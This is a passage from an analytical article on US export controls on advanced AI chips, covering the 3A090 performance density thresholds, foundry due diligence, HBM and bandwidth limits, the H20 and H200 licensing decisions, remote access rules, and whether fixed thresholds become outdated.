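In November 2024, Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, went further and argued that controls based on hardware performance could not work, because Chinese companies were still getting restricted chips and learning to do more with permitted ones. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model the Chinese company Tencent had released that month. According to its documentation, Tencent had trained it on H20s.

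The training code used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's older chips do not support, and a form of direct data transfer limited to datacenter products. These features limit the possible chips to a few modern datacenter models, but they do not show whether the code ran on H20s or H100s. The claim about the H20 therefore relies on Tencent's statement, and Tencent had publicly described using A100s in another project.

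If the statement is accurate, several techniques made the training practical. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so needs less arithmetic than its size suggests. Tencent also spread the model's parameters and other training data across many chips. The H20's 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the usual H100, made this easier.

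Gupta and colleagues wrote that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. That cannot refer to peak arithmetic performance, where the H20 has about 15% of the H100's. The headline of the news article they cite gives 41% fewer cores and 28% lower performance, but doesn't specify the task. The difference affects the argument because using a chip with three-quarters of the performance would be a minor inconvenience, while using one with 15% would take nearly seven times as many chip-hours for the same training run at equal efficiency. Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a company with enough H20s can train a competitive model, but it does little to show that the thresholds didn't hinder Tencent.

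Their warning about lowering the limits holds up better. They expected Nvidia to respond to any new threshold with a product just below it, as it had done with the RTX 4090D, because the Chinese market was too valuable to abandon. They recommended that the government instead identify harmful uses of AI, define benchmarks for them, and test what models trained on limited hardware could do.

Others have defended thresholds despite their flaws. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls the definition in 3A090 imperfect but says that the October 2023 revision appears to have covered the relevant chips, so widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention. Smuggling suggests that buyers did not consider the legal chips adequate substitutes. But the H20 was legal and very useful for inference, so "the relevant chips" must mean mainly those for training.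 SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* similarly argues that the controls as a whole, and those on chipmaking equipment in particular, work but need regular updates and stronger enforcement.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* has evidence for both sides. The 23.6-fold gap in TPP is far too large to be a formality. But the paper also argues that such gaps are unlikely to last, because restrictions give the other country a strong reason to develop alternatives. It cites Britain's controls on exporting textile machinery, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. The comparison is suggestive at best, because those controls failed over decades, and a delay of even a few years may be very valuable to a government that expects AI to advance quickly.

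Buyers can also still combine chips, which is the problem that performance density was supposed to solve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that export controls assume restricted parties can be stopped from combining weaker chips, but do not themselves provide a way to stop them. 3A090 does not limit how many unrestricted chips a customer may buy. Exporters must tell BIS the quantity when they sell under NAC, but not when they sell chips outside the entry.

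## How regulators have enforced and supplemented the measure since 2023

Nvidia publishes the specifications of its chips, so outsiders can classify them with simple arithmetic. A small or obscure designer may publish nothing, and then the foundry is best placed to notice an illegal order. The foundry knows the area of a die because it makes the die, but it can't readily determine the TPP, which it needs to calculate the performance density.

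According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries have difficulty telling from a customer's design file how fast the finished chip will be, and the contract may forbid them to analyze the file. Some customers also have another company package the dies, so the foundry never sees the finished product. Foundries had been relying largely on the customer's word, while BIS was seeing "persistent efforts" to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

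### From a warning sign to a presumption

In its October 2023 rule, BIS listed a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign for foundries. Foundries could check for both features themselves, and a foundry that found both had to investigate, whatever the customer claimed about performance.

BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds. For example, by commonly quoted specifications, Nvidia's L4 has about 36 billion transistors and ordinary graphics memory, so it would not have set off the warning, yet its density of 6.6 puts it in paragraph .a. BIS also worried that a customer could order dies just under the limit and have a packaging company build them into a product that exceeded the thresholds.

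The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or below, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a and is meant for datacenters. Taken literally, that includes the processor in a modern phone. The company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **A vetted designer.** The foundry may accept a statement of the chip's TPP and performance density from an "approved" or "authorized" designer. BIS named 33 approved designers at the start, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. Authorized designers are companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, without a Chinese parent, that agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS.
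- **Packaging by the foundry.** If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (a group that includes China), it may vouch for the transistor count.
- **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 listed packaging companies may vouch for the count instead.

For the two routes that use transistor counts, the finished package must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text reprinted in BIS's correction to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures* (2025) gives no figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting slip. To estimate the count, the foundry multiplies the die area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. This can greatly overstate the true number, so in close cases the foundry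 may use design software to estimate the count from the design file.

BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package under the 30-billion-transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. That looks optimistic judging by the H100, which has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,832. A chip with just under 30 billion transistors and the same TPP per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the 3A090.a threshold of 4,800. The chip would still legally fall under 3A090.a, but a foundry that knew only its transistor count could not tell.

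Idle circuits like those that lower the H20's performance density still count towards the transistor limit. At the H100's average transistor density, 30 billion transistors take up only about 305 square millimetres, so a designer whom BIS has not vetted can't pass the transistor test with a large, half-idle chip made on a modern process. Nvidia can still make such a chip because BIS has approved it and foundries may accept its figures.

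BIS had planned to let authorized designers keep that status after April 13, 2026, only if they applied for approval, and then for just 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, partly to give officials more time to process applications.

In November 2026, BIS closed both transistor-count routes to many designers. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean technology newspaper, the change affects any designer located or ultimately headquartered in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to the report, the change targets Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that split a design to keep each part under the transistor limit. BIS had adopted performance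 density to address the same problem, but it later went back to an absolute count, which invites splitting, because foundries could verify it.

A chip company headquartered in Singapore now has to get onto the approved list, because only designers from Taiwan and the partner countries can have authorized status. Small designers without approval had been the main users of the two closed routes, so honest startups will probably bear some of the burden.

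### Adding memory to the criteria

The 2023 thresholds take no account of memory. BIS began to change that with BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which introduced controls on HBM in December of that year. A new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM sold separately from a processor and uses another rate per unit of area:

**Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack**

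The control applies above 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre, for shipments to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A stack measuring 110 square millimetres would exceed that limit above 220 gigabytes per second, and a stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, delivers about 819. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* concludes that HBM2 can generally still be exported, but HBM2e and later generations generally cannot.

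As with processing power, dividing by area prevents a supplier from escaping the control by selling the same memory in smaller pieces. Exporters add up the areas of all stacked dies for logic, but for memory they use the area of the stack. This apparently means its footprint, so a taller stack does not get a lower score.

Paragraph .c does not cover HBM packaged with a chip whose main function is processing, so a Chinese company that could not import a stack of modern HBM could still buy the same kind of memory attached to an H20.

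The US government restricted the H20 separately, by notifying Nvidia rather than amending 3A090. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that officials had told it on April 9, 2025 that it would need a license to ship to China the H20 or any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The Financial Times reported the limits that Intel had given its Chinese customers: 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for links to other chips, or 1,700 for the two together. The H20 exceeds the memory limit, with a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second.

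Chip designers responded to the bandwidth limit much as they had to earlier limits. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing a chip for China with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second.

H20 sales never recovered. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and commitments it could no longer use. The US government agreed that summer to grant licenses in exchange for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October.

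### The H200 and a policy without density

In December 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, in return for 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms on January 15. Applications to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau now get case-by-case review, in place of a presumption of denial, if the chip has:

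- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By commonly quoted figures, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, while the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The TPP limit is so close to the MI325X's TPP that officials probably chose the products before setting the limits.

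This test does not use performance density. An applicant must report the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, interconnect bandwidth and peak power consumption, but not its die area. Density would have done little to distinguish the H200 from Nvidia's B200, which BIS left out. Density measures how advanced the silicon is, and the two chips differ mainly in how much silicon they contain. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, more than twice the H200's, but it has two large dies instead of one, so its density is only slightly higher, at roughly 22 compared with 19.4.

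Two of the conditions address problems that the density measure does not solve. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment and confirm the specifications, so BIS no longer depends on the seller's data sheet. The combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau also may not exceed half the TPP of that product the company has shipped to US customers. This cap restricts bulk purchases more directly than any threshold for a single chip, although the permitted total rises with US sales.

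On a plain reading, a Chinese company can apply for the stronger chip under the new policy but not for the weaker H20. The H20 is well under both technical limits, but Nvidia made it for China and sold almost none in the United States, so a quantity limit of half of American sales would allow almost no exports. The chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule.

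### What depends on 3A090 at the end of 2026

The 2023 density thresholds appear to still be in force. BIS reprinted them unchanged in February 2025. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) summarizes the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and lists no change to them. That rule, however, makes it matter more whether a chip falls under the entry.

The main addition concerns rented computing. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS said that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in another country. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the new rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, was meant to stop companies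 from using such rentals to get around the controls on shipments.

An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a datacenter that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the total may span several "linked" datacenters, and a license may become necessary if a datacenter takes on such customers after buying the chips. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

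This rule controls combined computing power, which the 2023 thresholds could address only indirectly. But it covers only chips in paragraphs .a and .b and products that contain them, so whether it covers a mid-range chip still depends on the chip's performance density. Under this rule, an exporter may need a license to send L4s to such a datacenter but does not need one to send V100s.

The classification also affects where and to whom a company can sell. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts customers headquartered in the United States. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance in May confirming that the 2023 license requirement applies to Chinese companies wherever they operate.

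The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip chips with a means of verifying their location. The bill defines the covered chips mainly by their control-list entries, including 3A090, so that entry's performance density thresholds would help determine which datacenter chips need the feature.

### Do fixed thresholds go out of date?

BIS set the density limits in October 2023 and gave no schedule for revising them, but chips keep improving. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* measures the rate of improvement by fitting exponential trends to the theoretical specifications of 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released from the mid-2000s through 2025.

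| Specification | Doubling time, all datacenter GPUs |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 1.67 years |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 years |
| Release price | 5.03 years |
| Power consumption | About 15 years |

If the 16-bit trend continues, the TPP of the best chip on the American market will double relative to a fixed limit about every 17 months. A fixed limit on bandwidth would fall behind less than half as fast, so the limits Intel described should go out of date more slowly than the 2023 thresholds.

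According to the study, allowing H200 exports cuts the B300's lead in TPP over the best exportable chip from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, the same as under the original 2022 rule, which allowed Nvidia to export the H800. In TPP per dollar, the lead halves to 2.57-fold.

These gaps depend heavily on 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, rather than the usual twice, and its official TPP is based on the 4-bit rate. At 8 bits, it is about 15 times as fast as the H20 and about 2.3 times as fast as the H200. The study also treats the H20 as exportable throughout 2025, which is consistent with the published thresholds but ignores the license requirement imposed in April.

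A government that wants to slow a rival has a reason to leave the thresholds unchanged as the gap widens. The restriction gets tighter every year without a new rule, and companies get no new occasion to lobby over the limits. Fixed limits are also easier to plan for. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the published thresholds and sold it for more than a year, but the unannounced change of April 2025 left it with billions of dollars' worth of chips and commitments it couldn't use.

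One argument for moving the limits is that they come to cover smaller chips as density rises. At the B300's density of roughly 35, a chip would reach a TPP of 1,600 with about 46 square millimetres of silicon, around half the size of an iPhone 11's processor. A datacenter chip that small would need a regular license, although BIS wrote the thresholds with frontier training in mind. A limit also loses much of its purpose once the other country can make equivalent chips. The study rates the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip it considers.

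That comparison is weaker than it sounds because it leaves out quantity. The same study cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will be 2.2% in 2027. A country with a few good chips can still gain a great deal from importing many more, and the study warns that H200 sales could help China build and deploy large models.

BIS has already set transistor-count limits for packages without HBM that rise on dates fixed years in advance. Designers can plan around these limits as they would around a constant one, and regulators face less pressure to rewrite them. Nothing obvious prevents BIS from doing the same with performance density, but it would have to guess the pace of progress. If the limit rose as fast as Nvidia's chips have improved, the gap between permitted chips and Nvidia's best would no longer widen.

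In January 2026, BIS left the thresholds unchanged, so the same chips still need a license, and instead changed how it judges applications. This is probably the more sensible approach while nobody knows how fast China's own chips will improve, because officials can go back to refusing licenses without redefining which chips need one. Exporters can now infer much less from a chip's classification about whether they can sell it.
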